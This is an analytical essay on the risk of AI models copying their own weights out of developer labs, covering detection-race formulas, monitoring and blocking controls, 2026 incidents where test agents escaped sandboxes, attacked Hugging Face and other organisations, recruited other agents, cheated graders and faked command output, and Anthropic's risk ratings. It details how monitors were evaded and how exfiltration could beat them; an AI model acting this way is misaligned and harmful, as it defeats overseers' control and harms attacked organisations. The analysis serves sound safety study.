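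The programme excludes states, by contrast, because of their skill. Anthropic considers Mythos Preview very capable at cybersecurity and therefore better at working around restrictions. OpenAI has disclosed that models used a previously unknown vulnerability to escape a sealed sandbox. An ordinary coding agent can therefore start with a basic insider's access and some of a state attacker's skills. Anthropic's categories don't cover this combination well, so it is safest to treat such an agent as outside the programme's scope.

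In the 2025 policy, Anthropic also explains that it left out the strongest outside attackers because it expected tests to confirm that its models would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm. That may be true of a state that already has its own experts and laboratories, but the reasoning doesn't apply to agents. When a model copies itself out, the danger comes from the model running without supervision, regardless of what the thief could do beforehand.

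Anthropic wrote in August that it now had to deal with the risk of its own models hacking out of its systems, and that its use of agents had outgrown traditional access controls and monitoring. From April it prioritised security over other work, including research where necessary, and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. The resulting changes included blocking outbound traffic and reducing standing access.

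### The race against detection

If nothing else interrupts the transfer, the time available to a thief who gets past the access controls (*D* in the earlier calculations) is the time people take to notice the transfer plus the time they then take to stop it.

The time it takes to detect a breach can differ enormously from the time it takes to contain it. ai.rud.is describes a case from April 2026 in which contractors at data-labelling companies obtained a key that let them use Mythos Preview and other models. They had access to Mythos Preview for about two weeks, and Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it. The contractors never had access to any weights, and alarms around weights should be much more sensitive, but the case gives a rough idea of the two delays. At 10 Gbit/s, 5 TB of weights could leave in 67 minutes, so a 90-minute response could come too late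 even if the alarm went off at the first byte. At 100 GB a day, 1 TB would take ten days, so a 90-minute response would be fast enough, but only if somebody noticed the transfer before the tenth day.

Brown and colleagues describe the race with a simple formula. They assume that the developer has a fixed chance *p* of detecting the theft each day, and that a thief who is detected before the end fails. If the theft takes *T* days,

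success = (1 − *p*)^*T*.

To estimate *T*, they consider a thief who controls the inference servers and hides the weights in answers sent to the thief's own accounts. In their highest estimates, the thief has 200,000 accounts and can use a tenth of the output those accounts receive. If each account receives ten pages of text a day, extracting a 3.6 TB model would take 6,000 days, or 188 days after 32× compression. They set *p* at 0.1 per cent, so compression would raise the thief's chance of success from 0.2 to 83 per cent. The type of output matters even more. If each account also received half an hour of video a day, the same figures imply that the uncompressed model could be extracted in less than four hours.

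A more watchful developer might have a 5 per cent chance of detecting the theft each day. A theft lasting 100 days would then succeed 0.6 per cent of the time. Compressing the weights 16× would shorten the theft to 6.25 days and raise the chance of success to 73 per cent. Small daily chances of detection add up over months, so for slow thefts the formula is a good reason to think compression is dangerous.

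The formula gives absurd results for a single session. With *p* still at 5 per cent, an eight-hour theft would succeed 98 per cent of the time and a one-hour theft 99.8 per cent. But sending the same file in eight hours instead of 100 days means sending it 300 times as fast. For 1 TB, the rate rises from under 1 Mbit/s, which could easily go unnoticed, to 278 Mbit/s, yet the formula gives both transfers the same chance of detection per day. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that their model ignores any effect of the attacker's activity on the rate of detection.

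One way to correct this is to let the risk of detection depend on speed. Suppose that the risk per unit of time is *a* × *R*^*m*, where *R* is the transfer rate and *a* and *m* describe the monitoring. A file of size *F* takes a time *F* / *R* to send, so

success = exp(−*a* × *F* × *R*^(*m*−1)).

If *m* is 0, speed doesn't affect the risk per hour, so the formula above applies and going faster always helps the thief. If *m* is 1, doubling the speed doubles the risk per hour but halves the number of hours, so only the size of the file matters. The eight-hour theft would then have the same 0.6 per cent chance of success as the 100-day one. If *m* is 2, the eight-hour theft would have practically no chance. Nobody has published a measurement of *m* for a real lab, but it is probably higher on a server that normally sends only text than on a research cluster.

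The corrected formula still treats detection as stopping the transfer immediately. A very fast transfer can set off every alarm and still finish before a person responds. Rinberg and colleagues treat such thefts as a separate class, and give the example of 10,000 compromised servers that each leak one ten-thousandth of the weights. A theft within one session is therefore most likely to succeed if it is fast enough to finish before anyone responds, or slow enough to look ordinary but still finish in time. An egress limit makes the fast kind of theft much harder.

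### Checking answers for slow leaks

Slow leaks of the weights through a model's answers need a different defence. Rinberg and colleagues propose inference verification, which checks that the text leaving a server is what the model would have produced. A thief who hides data in the answers has to alter them, and a separate trusted server can look for the alterations.

The method was tested on open models of 3 to 30 billion parameters. On the largest, it kept the hidden data a thief could send below 0.5 per cent of the traffic, which makes a theft at least 200 times slower. By the paper's calculation, stealing a 1 TB model would take more than 200 days instead of about one. The paper gives the false alarm rate as 1 per cent in one place and 0.01 per cent in another, a difference that matters a great deal to a company that sends billions of answers.

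The method is useful against a thief who can use many sessions or control a server for months. Even without the method, one agent writing at ordinary speed couldn't get its weights out as text within a session, and the method doesn't inspect file transfers that bypass the model's answers.

### Blocking an action or reviewing it afterwards

A blocking control stops an action before it takes effect, while asynchronous monitoring reviews actions after they have happened. Asynchronous monitoring takes fewer resources and interferes less with legitimate work. If an agent weakens a piece of shared code, a reviewer who finds out the next day can usually restore it, but finding out a day later that the weights have left is too late to bring them back. Anthropic writes that some dangers involve "unrecoverable actions, for which asynchronous monitoring is an unsuitable mitigation".

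It adds that a fairly quick response to a successful theft could still reduce the harm considerably. Late detection is more useful when the transfer is slow. A monitor that takes a day to raise an alarm can't stop a transfer that takes an hour, but it could stop one that takes ten days.

Anthropic's main asynchronous monitoring system uses Claude models to read records of its agents' work. According to ai.rud.is, the system's coverage at the time of the August report ranged from every output with extended thinking in the most common agent programs to 0.2 per cent of some other internal traffic in which models used tools. Further filters reduced the alarms to about 50 agent runs a week for researchers to read. By the end of August, Anthropic had extended the system to most other internal use of its frontier models as agents. These figures don't include the delay between an action and a person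 reading about it, which determines whether someone could stop a model from copying its weights in time.

Tests of the April version gave mixed results. When Anthropic hid five records from a practice attack in a day's ordinary traffic, the later filters passed four of them on to researchers. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking the system. The monitor then in use caught 14 of 15 groups of attacks written by a model, but almost none that used the employee's best strategy. Anthropic thinks Mythos Preview would be unlikely to find such a strategy by itself, because it doesn't know the system's weaknesses and can't practise attacking it. The company admits that this argument relies significantly on "security by obscurity". It holds only if the model remains ignorant of the weaknesses, and each new model is likely to be better at guessing them.

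For the most autonomous internal work, Anthropic also uses either a sandbox or a classifier that can block an agent's command before it runs. Anthropic had not tested either barrier against the routes to disaster in its April assessment, and it thought Mythos Preview could probably get past at least one of the two barriers. It still expected them to make an attempt slightly less likely to succeed and harder to hide.

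Since the summer's incidents, Anthropic has added a stronger blocking control to its test environments. A classifier looks for attempts to escape, aggressive probing of the environment and unexpected internet access. If it detects any of these, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. A modified version covers high-risk training environments. This is the right kind of control for weight theft, which can't be undone, because it stops the action before it happens. But Anthropic describes it as a safeguard for testing and training, and an agent doing ordinary engineering work is more likely than one in those environments to have permissions that could help it reach the weights.

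The August report, as ai.rud.is recounts it, describes a case in which access controls and monitoring failed together. An employee whose AI use Anthropic neither logged nor monitored gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led the agent to start helper agents that skipped the usual permission checks. Anthropic found out because one of the helpers deleted a large number of jobs. The company believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this. Copying a file doesn't remove the original, so a theft in the same circumstances might have gone unnoticed. Anthropic says its newer blocking controls would very likely have prevented the agents from skipping the checks.

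### Why repeated attempts give limited reassurance

Anthropic's case for asynchronous monitoring depends partly on a calculation about how often a misbehaving model would act. Suppose that a model gets *n* good opportunities to attack and takes each one independently with the same probability. The model might do best to attack exactly once, since a second attempt gives monitors a second chance. But independent copies can't easily arrange this. The chance of exactly one attack is greatest when the probability is 1/*n*, and the chance of some other number is then

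1 − (1 − 1/*n*)^(*n*−1).

With three opportunities, a model attacking at the best-tuned rate has a 56 per cent chance of attacking either never or at least twice. This chance approaches 63 per cent as the number of opportunities, *n*, grows, and any other rate makes it higher for the same *n*. (The footnote in Anthropic's assessment leaves out the first "1 −" in the formula, but its percentages are right.)

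The 63 per cent is less comforting when broken down. With many opportunities, it is the sum of a 37 per cent chance that the model never attacks and only a 26 per cent chance that it attacks at least twice.

| Average number of attacks | Never | Exactly once | Twice or more | Exactly once, if it attacks at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 9% | 0.5% | 95% |
| 1 | 37% | 37% | 26% | 58% |
| 3 | 5% | 15% | 80% | 16% |

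A model that attacks often will almost certainly do so more than once. A model that attacks only in rare contexts will probably never attack, but if it does, there will probably be no second attempt to catch. Audits are also least likely to find such a model.

The assumption of independence may also fail. Zvi argues that people with only one chance at something risky often wait until they are cornered or have overwhelming evidence that it will work, and that capable models may eventually do the same. A model that could recognise an unusually good opportunity would not act at random. Anthropic thinks this is unlikely at present because Mythos Preview shows little sign of such careful strategy.

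For a theft of weights, there is a further problem even if the model does try repeatedly. Each attempt is another chance for monitors to catch it, but also another chance for it to succeed. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability *q*, and that monitors detect a failed attempt with probability *d*, after which the developer prevents any more. If the model would otherwise keep trying, the chance that the weights eventually get out is

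*q* / (*q* + (1 − *q*) × *d*).

Suppose a model keeps trying to copy its weights out until it succeeds or is caught, and each attempt has a 10 per cent chance of success. If monitors catch 80 per cent of failed attempts, the chance that it eventually succeeds is about 12 per cent. If they catch only 20 per cent, it is about 36 per cent. Good monitoring therefore prevents many later attempts, but even perfect detection of failures can't bring the risk below the 10 per cent chance that the first attempt works. Anthropic accordingly claims this layer of defence only for threats it can recover from. Reducing the chance that a given attempt succeeds requires controls that act before the transfer finishes.

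## Incidents in which models left their test environments

In the summer of 2026, several AI companies and a government institute discovered that agents they were testing had attacked real organisations over the internet. The incidents are good evidence on whether an agent can find a route to an outside machine and whether anybody stops it in time, which are two of the four conditions for a single-session copy. They are much weaker evidence on the other two, whether an agent could read the weights and whether it could send enough data.

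The largest incident began on 8 July, when agents taking a hacking test inside OpenAI got out of their sandboxes and onto the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and some came from GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI let three researchers from METR and Redwood Research examine the records. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents contacted one another through an improvised message board, although OpenAI meant them to work in isolation. About 700 of them joined the attack.

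OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes three cases in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems. Anthropic found a fourth case in August. In all four, a configuration error had left a test environment connected to the internet.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave its agents internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them. Meta and Google have also confirmed that their models entered real companies' systems during tests.

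| Case | Runs | What the agents reached | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models, July | About 700 in the main attack | Parts of Hugging Face's production systems | Hugging Face, which cut off access after about two days; OpenAI, after 11.5 days |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | One company's production database | Anthropic, in its July review |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | 15 systems that installed its malicious software, and through one of them a security company's database | Anthropic, in its July review |
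| Anthropic research model | 1 | One company's web application | Anthropic, in its July review |
| Early Claude Opus 4.6, January | 1 | Other organisations' systems | Anthropic, about seven months later |
| AISI's tests, 25–28 July | 10 | A public code-sharing site and some of its users | AISI, within about three days |

### Long runs, alone and in groups

Anthropic's cases come closest to a single session. According to Anthropic's later assessment, one Claude instance worked alone for roughly 10 to 34 hours in each of the seven runs. One agent can therefore gain outside access and keep working well past the eight-hour window. An agent that spent 34 hours sending data would need to average only 65 Mbit/s to send 1 TB, though these agents spent part of their time gaining access.

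Some of OpenAI's agents ran for longer. Wijk and colleagues describe one that assigned work to hundreds of others. It sent about 20 per cent of all assignments on the message board on 9 July and about 5 per cent on 11 July, so it must have run for more than a day and probably for about two. The three-day window used in the calculations therefore looks less generous than before.

The incident also included programs that outlasted a session. Some of OpenAI's agents left behind automatic processes that reported back to the message board after the agents had submitted their answers and stopped running. On 19 July, agents based on a different internal model found keys and tools left over from the earlier attack and used them to regain administrator access to an internal service. In AISI's tests, one agent published instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and followed them.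 Evidently, an agent can continue work from another session without a person arranging it.

Enlisting other copies also proved easier than Anthropic assumes in its argument about context-dependent misalignment. Wijk and colleagues studied 533 agents already using the message board before the attack on Hugging Face. Over 90 per cent joined the attack, many after reasoning that it was outside their task or unethical. Recruiting them may have been unusually easy, because many were stuck on impossible tasks and wanted the same thing. An agent that wanted help to steal weights would have less to offer, and some agents refused even in this case.

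Anthropic also expects staff to notice such messages within days. OpenAI's agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days, and responders did not shut the board down until 20 July. Anthropic has its own monitoring, but the case makes its expectation harder to rely on.

### How much data moved

The largest transfer with a published size is a 731 MB file of private test material, about 1/1,400 of a terabyte. OpenAI's technical report also mentions a 16 MB archive, four private code repositories and many credentials. In Anthropic's most serious case, Opus 4.7 gained access to several hundred rows of a company's data. AISI does not give a data volume.

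The 731 MB file also isn't good evidence about theft from a lab, because the agents downloaded it into OpenAI's environment from outside. They did send material out, including credentials and software images that they stored in a stranger's account, but OpenAI hasn't published how much they sent or how fast. The incident therefore shows that a route to the outside existed, but not whether it could have carried a terabyte.

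The agents took little data because they wanted little, so the small volumes also don't show that they couldn't have moved more. Hugging Face stores model weights for a large part of the AI industry, and the agents had administrator-level access to some of its systems. According to Hugging Face's technical timeline, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that seemed to be connected with the hacking tests.

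### Whether any developer's weights were in reach

None of the published accounts from OpenAI, Anthropic, AISI or Hugging Face describes a model copying its own weights, or a related model's, out of a developer's systems. They describe models gaining outside access, breaking into systems, stealing small amounts of data and, in OpenAI's case, attacking the developer's own infrastructure.

Anthropic states that Claude did not exfiltrate itself in any of the first three cases, and that the tests ran on dedicated machines with no access to Anthropic's sensitive internal systems. The fourth case came to light after that statement, but it happened in a test from the same outside partner, and Anthropic found no sign that the model pursued any goal beyond its task. AISI's agents did not attack AISI's own systems. Outside testers normally use a model through its developer's servers, so the weights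 were probably not on AISI's machines.

OpenAI's case is less clear. On 19 July, agents gained full administrator control of one of its research clusters. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the cluster as one that supported its virtual machine environments, which suggests that it ran sandboxes and didn't hold models. The agents also read 956 secrets, such as passwords and keys, from a cloud service where the company kept them. OpenAI doesn't state whether any of those secrets would have given access to model weights.

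OpenAI then moved the saved versions of the research model and its relatives into restricted storage, deleted the available copies from their "original research locations" and began changing the encryption keys. Evidently, there had been copies in less restricted parts of the research systems. It is not publicly known whether an administrator of the compromised cluster could have read them. Wijk and colleagues can't settle the question because the attack on OpenAI's infrastructure was outside the scope of their investigation.

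The LessWrong participant who demanded proof that no weights had left OpenAI therefore still lacks a direct answer. The weights probably did not leave. The agents were looking for ways to pass a test, and a transfer of several terabytes should have stood out in the network records that OpenAI and its outside investigators later reviewed. But of the cases described here, agents came closest to meeting the first condition in this one, and they did so from a sandbox.

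### How long the agents went unnoticed

OpenAI's agents reached the internet just after midnight UTC on 8 July. The alert that led to their discovery came about 11.5 days later, at 12:03 on 19 July. Sending 1 TB in that time would require an average of 8 Mbit/s, which is less than the illustrative cap of 100 GB a day would allow. This assumes their connection stayed open throughout, which it may not have.

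There had been earlier warnings. Agents first used an unauthorised route to the internet on 26 May, and around that time an OpenAI team noticed the message board and the forbidden access. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity inside the research network. The staff on call traced it to the hacking test but advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of an internal service. The responders took the service offline, fixed the known weaknesses and let the tests resume on 7 July, but the agents were back on the internet within about a day.

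People at OpenAI detected parts of the activity three times but did not end it, because nobody had connected them. OpenAI admits that the leaders responsible for the response in early July did not recognize the significance of the agents' communication. The daily chance of detection in Brown and colleagues' formula should be the chance that somebody notices the activity, understands it and acts, which may be much lower.

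Responders began shutting down the test runs at 17:37, more than five and a half hours after the final alert. In the meantime, the agents read the 956 secrets, took control of the underlying machines and created an administrator account. An uncapped 1 Gbit/s connection could have carried 2.5 TB in that time.

According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), language models that sort its security alerts helped to flag the intrusion, which took place over a weekend. The company then used other models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, finishing in hours work that would usually take days. It published its account on 16 July, before anyone knew whose agents were responsible.

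AISI's case is the only one in which outgoing data led to the agents' detection. On the morning of 28 July, its monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through an anonymity network. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and had stopped every run within an hour. This is close to the alarm a developer would want around its weights, but it was triggered by the kind of connection, and AISI doesn't mention the volume of data. An agent sending data to an ordinary cloud service might have looked normal. The unsanctioned behaviour had also begun on 25 July, so the alarm could have come up to three days late.

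Anthropic's delays were the longest. The earliest of its first three cases dated from April, and nobody noticed any of them until late July. The two victims Anthropic could reach at that point hadn't noticed either. Its July review missed the January case because the company had not realised that those runs had internet access. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review 9.2 million of them, without finding anything else as serious. These delays show how long an agent's misbehaviour can remain in the records before anybody looks. They are a poor estimate of how long a theft of weights would go unnoticed, because a developer presumably watches its weight storage far more closely than an outside partner's test environment.

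The records may be unreliable. Wijk and colleagues found that in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, agents had faked the results of some of their own commands. All the fakes they found were small tests, and the preparations remained visible in the transcripts. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed altered the logs that its graders and monitors see. The two statements are hard to reconcile, and the difference matters to anyone who relies on the records afterwards. Faked records would also mislead human investigators, though the agents were apparently trying to fool an automated scorer.

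Anthropic's newer after-the-fact monitors missed the Mythos 5 attack when the company ran them on its old cases. The model's repeated assertions that it was in a simulation led them to classify the attack as causing no real harm.

### Allowances for the test conditions

In these incidents, the developers had switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking to measure what the models could do. OpenAI repeated the hacking test with the instructions and software that surround ChatGPT in normal use, and found that the tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. Anthropic calculates that the classifiers on its released model Claude Fable 5 would have blocked its three main cases.

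That is reassuring about products, but less so about agents inside a lab. An agent with a route to the weights would be an internal one, and internal research agents don't always run with the safeguards used in products. For example, OpenAI already monitored the reasoning of most of its internal coding agents, but not of the agents in this test.

The barriers also differed. Anthropic's agents went through a connection left open by mistake, and AISI's used one they were allowed to use, so neither case shows that a model can defeat a working barrier. OpenAI's case does, more than once, because the agents got out again after the company had repaired the weaknesses it knew about. It is therefore the most relevant evidence of what a model could do against a developer that has set up its defences correctly.

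The agents' aims were narrow. OpenAI (2026) at first reported that the models wanted to take test solutions from Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had already largely worked out the answers, and mainly wanted to learn how the test would be scored so that they could make their cheating look legitimate. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, 93 per cent were among those 198. The longer agents worked without success, the more likely they were to join in.

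Anthropic had predicted that an attempt to copy weights would most likely begin as an extreme workaround by an agent stuck on a difficult task. The incidents partly support this prediction. Stuck agents did resort to extreme workarounds, but none is known to have copied a model to help finish its task, perhaps because OpenAI's agents already had hundreds of other agents to call on.

Newer models may be less inclined to behave this way. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is cautious about the result because the newer models took the harmful action only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated.

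### Changes since July

OpenAI first shut down the reported workloads that used the research model's family and locked down the weights, both by 23 July. It found and shut down one more version on 29 July. It also paused reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold at the end of August.

The longer-term changes relate to all four conditions. OpenAI is further restricting access to weights and limiting its research clusters to a short list of approved outside destinations. High-risk work is not allowed to reach the internet, even indirectly. Two separate layers of network controls enforce this, so compromising one machine or service should not be enough to get out. OpenAI is also adding detection of data theft and unusual data volumes on the remaining connections, but it hasn't announced a cap on total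 volume.

OpenAI has also set targets for its response. Models now monitor the reasoning and actions of agents in training and testing, and the goal is to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. For the most severe alerts, someone is on call day and night and must pause the activity unless the team can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI believes this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. However, the company tuned the monitors with hindsight, so they may do less well against something new.

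An hour is much better than 11.5 days, but still too slow to stop a transfer over a fast connection. OpenAI is working on tools that would end a test automatically if nobody responds, and eventually wants fully automatic shutdowns for severe problems.

Anthropic reports that its new monitors, which can block actions in real time, reliably catch the behaviour in its past cases. It has also asked outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to keep those models off the internet by default and to check the isolation before every evaluation. It wants testers to first have the model try to escape under close supervision, and to confirm that the task can be solved. A review of Anthropic's own recent tests found no case of a model breaking out of its sandbox to reach outside systems, but found several configuration errors that models had used.

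AISI now requires a reason for granting any internet access. It is also building finer controls on that access, as well as monitoring that can block an action during a test. Hugging Face has changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

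## Developers' tests and risk assessments

Nobody has reported that any agent in the summer's incidents tried to take model weights, so the incidents don't show whether one would have succeeded. Developers have to answer that question partly from tests and partly from judgement. Anthropic has published its answers in a series of risk assessments since October 2025 and has become less confident over time.

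### Tests of ability

In the first assessment, Anthropic considered a Claude Opus 4 agent with roughly the permissions of a typical technical employee. The company thought it "unlikely, though not impossible" that the agent could get its weights out without anyone stopping it. Anthropic acknowledged that it had no direct evaluations of this. It based the judgement on what it knew about the model's general abilities and on three tests of whether the model could misbehave unnoticed.

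Opus 4 often made clear errors on tasks that took more than tens of minutes of independent work, even in small programming projects, where Anthropic had tried hardest to get good results. It sometimes got two-digit sums wrong, and it tried to receive payments using account numbers it had made up. An agent with these weaknesses would probably have made a visible mistake between finding its weights and sending them.

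The first of the three tests, SHADE-Arena, gives an agent an ordinary task and a harmful side task that it must complete without getting caught. Opus 4 did badly, and when allowed to reason at length before acting, it could not keep the side task out of its written reasoning. In the second test, Opus 4 had to do deliberately poor research without a weaker model noticing. Its work was generally either adequate or so obviously sabotaged that the weaker model would catch it often enough.

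The third test measured how well the model could time attacks when only some of its work would be checked. It had to attack rarely enough to escape the spot checks but often enough to attack at least once. Opus 4 did extremely poorly in the versions closest to real use, but it was somewhat competent when it could easily foresee which work would be monitored. That exception is relevant to weight theft because an agent that knows which work is unmonitored doesn't have to get the frequency of its attacks right.

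All three tests concern the fourth condition for a single-session copy, that nobody stops it. They don't involve reaching any weights, finding a route out or moving a large file. Anthropic wasn't confident that it had seen the model's best performance, and thought that better prompts might noticeably improve the results. A model that scores low on such a test may therefore be capable of more than it did there.

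Anthropic published its *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 on 10 February 2026 and repeated most of the analysis later that month in its broader *Risk Report* (2026). Both reports list observations that would undermine the claim that stealing weights is difficult. One would be a model no more capable than Opus 4.6 copying out weights, or other data of similar size under similar protection. Another would be the discovery of "further weaknesses" in the company's security controls.

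The first observation would be a direct demonstration, but the summer's incidents don't provide it, since the largest transfer with a published size was under a gigabyte. The second has arguably happened. By April, Anthropic had found errors in its security processes while developing Claude Mythos Preview. It did not think the errors posed significant risks with a model that capable, but thought the same standard of rigour would not be enough for more capable ones.

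Decoys could provide another kind of direct evidence. Anthropic's policy history (2026) includes a 2024 plan to place fake model weights in its systems and watch for anyone who accesses them. An agent that reached a decoy would show that it could get somewhere it shouldn't, without putting the real weights at risk.

By April the indirect tests had also become less reassuring. Mythos Preview was better than earlier models at keeping a hidden purpose out of its written reasoning, and it still struggled with subtlety, though less than they had. Anthropic thought the model "somewhat likely" to fail to break out of its sandboxes. Anthropic was increasingly using Mythos Preview itself to look for holes in those sandboxes, so even this modest claim depended on the model not holding back.

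### Tests of willingness

A honeypot is a simulated situation that makes misbehaviour look easy and rewarding. In 2025 Anthropic put Opus 4 in many honeypots where copying itself out seemed very likely to succeed, and the model never tried this on its own initiative. It tried only in unusual conversations where an automated tester had led it, over many turns, to believe that escaping was the ethical choice.

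Anthropic wasn't certain that this restraint would hold if the model learned it was about to be taken out of service. Anthropic couldn't adapt its scenarios that tested for blackmail to produce an escape attempt, but it found the model's behaviour in those scenarios concerning.

A smaller test tempted Opus 4 to leak documents. The model worked as a coding agent and came across apparent evidence of severe wrongdoing at a fictional AI company. In 11 scenarios with 10 runs each, it never sent the data out. With no leaks in *n* independent runs, the true rate could still be as high as about

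3 / *n*

at 95 per cent confidence. For 110 runs that is 2.7 per cent, and the real uncertainty is larger because ten runs of one scenario aren't fully independent. The result makes it unlikely that leaking is a common response to such a temptation. It can't exclude a response that occurs once in a thousand times, and a single successful theft of weights would be enough.

A model's behaviour in a honeypot isn't evidence about whether it could copy its weights out of a lab, because the testers build the scene so that the theft looks easy. A model that attempts the theft has to beat only the obstacles the testers chose to simulate. If it declines, the testers don't learn whether it could have got past the real controls, and it may have declined because it recognised the test.

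Honeypot tests may also miss the kind of attempt that Anthropic considers most likely, in which an agent stuck on a difficult task copies a model elsewhere to finish the job. Such an agent isn't trying to escape, so it might ignore an opportunity to do so in a honeypot, yet take the same opportunity when that seemed to be the only way to complete its work.

### How the ratings changed

For each route to disaster, Anthropic gives its reasons for thinking serious harm is unlikely and rates how much reassurance each reason provides. A "weak" rating for weight security therefore means that the controls add little to the case that this particular model is safe, not that they are poor in general. The ratings for self-exfiltration changed as follows.

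| Reason for reassurance | October 2025 (Opus 4) | February 2026 (Opus 4.6) | April 2026 (Mythos Preview) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model is unlikely to try | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| An escape would do limited harm | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Monitoring would detect an attempt | Strong | Moderate | Weak |
| Security around the weights | Moderate | Weak | Weak |
| The model would struggle to survive outside | Moderate | Weak | Not listed separately |

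The two February reports give the same ratings. In April, Anthropic still rated its security weak, even though the rating now also covered sandboxes, classifiers that block commands, and monitoring after the event.

The security rating could have fallen because models improved, even if the controls got no worse. In 2025 Anthropic thought that its limits on outgoing data and its rule requiring a second person's approval gave fairly strong assurance against agents that were less able than human experts or knew little about its systems. Models were becoming less likely to fit that description. Opus 4 had been unreliable beyond tens of minutes of independent work. Anthropic described Opus 4.6 as highly capable, though not fully reliable, at many tasks that would take a human specialist hours, and described Mythos Preview the same way for tasks that would take hours or days.

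The jump to Mythos Preview was also larger than the jumps between earlier releases. Anthropic's February assessment had listed gradual progress as one of its assumptions. Because of the larger jump, Anthropic gave less weight in April to its experience with previous models.

Anthropic's stated confidence that it would detect an escape attempt fell between February and April. Until February, the company thought it very likely that a model attempting to escape would have to make this obvious in its written reasoning, and it expected the model to fail visibly much more often than it succeeded. In April, it changed "very likely" to "likely" and wrote only that the model "would not necessarily succeed on its first attempt". It also dropped its 2025 argument that attempts would often come from agents working interactively with an employee, who could read the reasoning and step in. This kind of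 oversight becomes less reliable as agents do more of their work alone.

One estimate became more reassuring. In 2025 and February, Anthropic thought it more likely than not that its monitors would detect a failed attempt, and in April it thought this "likely". But catching failures helps less when fewer attempts fail. For example, if each attempt has a 10 per cent chance of success and monitors catch 55 per cent of failures, the earlier formula for repeated attempts gives a 17 per cent chance that a model that keeps trying gets its weights out. If the chance of success rises to 30 per cent and monitors catch 80 per cent of failures, the result is 35 per cent. Anthropic doesn't attach numbers to its words, so these figures are only guesses at what such a change might look like.

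In April, Anthropic considered any given attempt "somewhat unlikely to succeed". Its 2025 judgment, "unlikely, though not impossible", was about whether an agent could manage the theft at all. Since an agent might get more than one attempt, Anthropic has probably lost more confidence than the change in wording suggests. It does not expect an agent to get many attempts, because it thinks its monitoring would likely detect a failure and give the company time to add further protection.

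In 2025, Anthropic rated both its monitoring and its security "weak" as protection against a model leaking confidential documents. Documents are small, most technical employees could collect many of them, and a handful of leaks could do serious damage. The company was then much more confident that it could protect something as large as its weights. By April 2026, less than six months later, it rated both protections "weak" for the weights too.

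### What the assessment now depends on

Anthropic splits each risk into the chance that a model attempts something and the chance that the attempt succeeds. With *A* and *Q* for those two chances and *H* for the harm that follows a success, the expected harm is

*A* × *Q* × *H*.

The ratings that concern *Q* are now weak, so most of the reassurance has to come from the model's disposition and the limited damage that Anthropic expects after an escape. If *Q* triples, the product of *A* and *H* has to fall to a third of its former value to keep the risk constant, but Anthropic's ratings for both stayed at moderate. Anthropic called the overall risk from Mythos Preview "very low, but higher than for previous models", though that assessment covers six routes to disaster together.

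Mythos Preview had the opportunity to perform most of the dangerous actions on Anthropic's list, and the company also concluded that limits on the model's access could not, on their own, rule out any of them.

There is fairly good evidence about how the model tends to behave in ordinary use. Anthropic's alignment assessment drew heavily on records of real internal use, which should include some situations close to the dangerous ones. The main problem it found was that the model would sometimes ignore instructions and common sense to get round a technical obstacle, though it was usually open about doing so. Monitoring found the model being dishonest about such actions, or trying to make them harder to notice, in fewer than 0.0002 per cent of outputs (two in a million). A model that works all day across a company produces a great many outputs, so even this low rate could amount to several cases.

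The rating relies heavily on judgement, as a comparison with the risk of an unauthorised copy inside the company shows. In April, Anthropic took only weak reassurance from the model's disposition that it would not set up an internal copy, because such a copy might help with a task, for instance by getting round a permission or a usage limit. A copy outside the company might help in the same way, but Anthropic took moderate reassurance there because it thought so extreme and prolonged a violation unlikely. This is plausible, but nobody can say how much less likely an outside copy is than an internal one, and OpenAI's agents later committed violations that were both extreme and prolonged.

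The case for limited harm seems even weaker. It rests partly on Anthropic's view that an escaped model would have less potential for major or irreversible harm than most of the other dangers the company considers, such as the corruption of safety research. But a danger can rank low on that list and still be serious, and thieves could take the escaped weights even if the model never managed to run itself.

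The rest of the case is an unusual argument that appears, almost word for word, in all of these assessments. Anthropic suggests that catching a model in the act would reduce future risk so much that this arguably outweighs the damage from a success. Let *B* be the benefit of catching an attempt and *D* the damage from a successful one, and let *c* and *s* be the chances of each. Attempts do more good than harm, on average, only if

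*B* / *D* > *s* / *c*.

If developers caught 90 per cent of attempts and the rest succeeded, the benefit from each caught attempt would need to be only a ninth of the damage from each successful one. At 60 per cent, it would need to be two thirds. The argument therefore weakens as detection does, yet its wording hardly changed when the rating for detection fell from strong to weak. It also relies on averages, which offer little reassurance if the first attempt succeeds.

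### The August 2026 report

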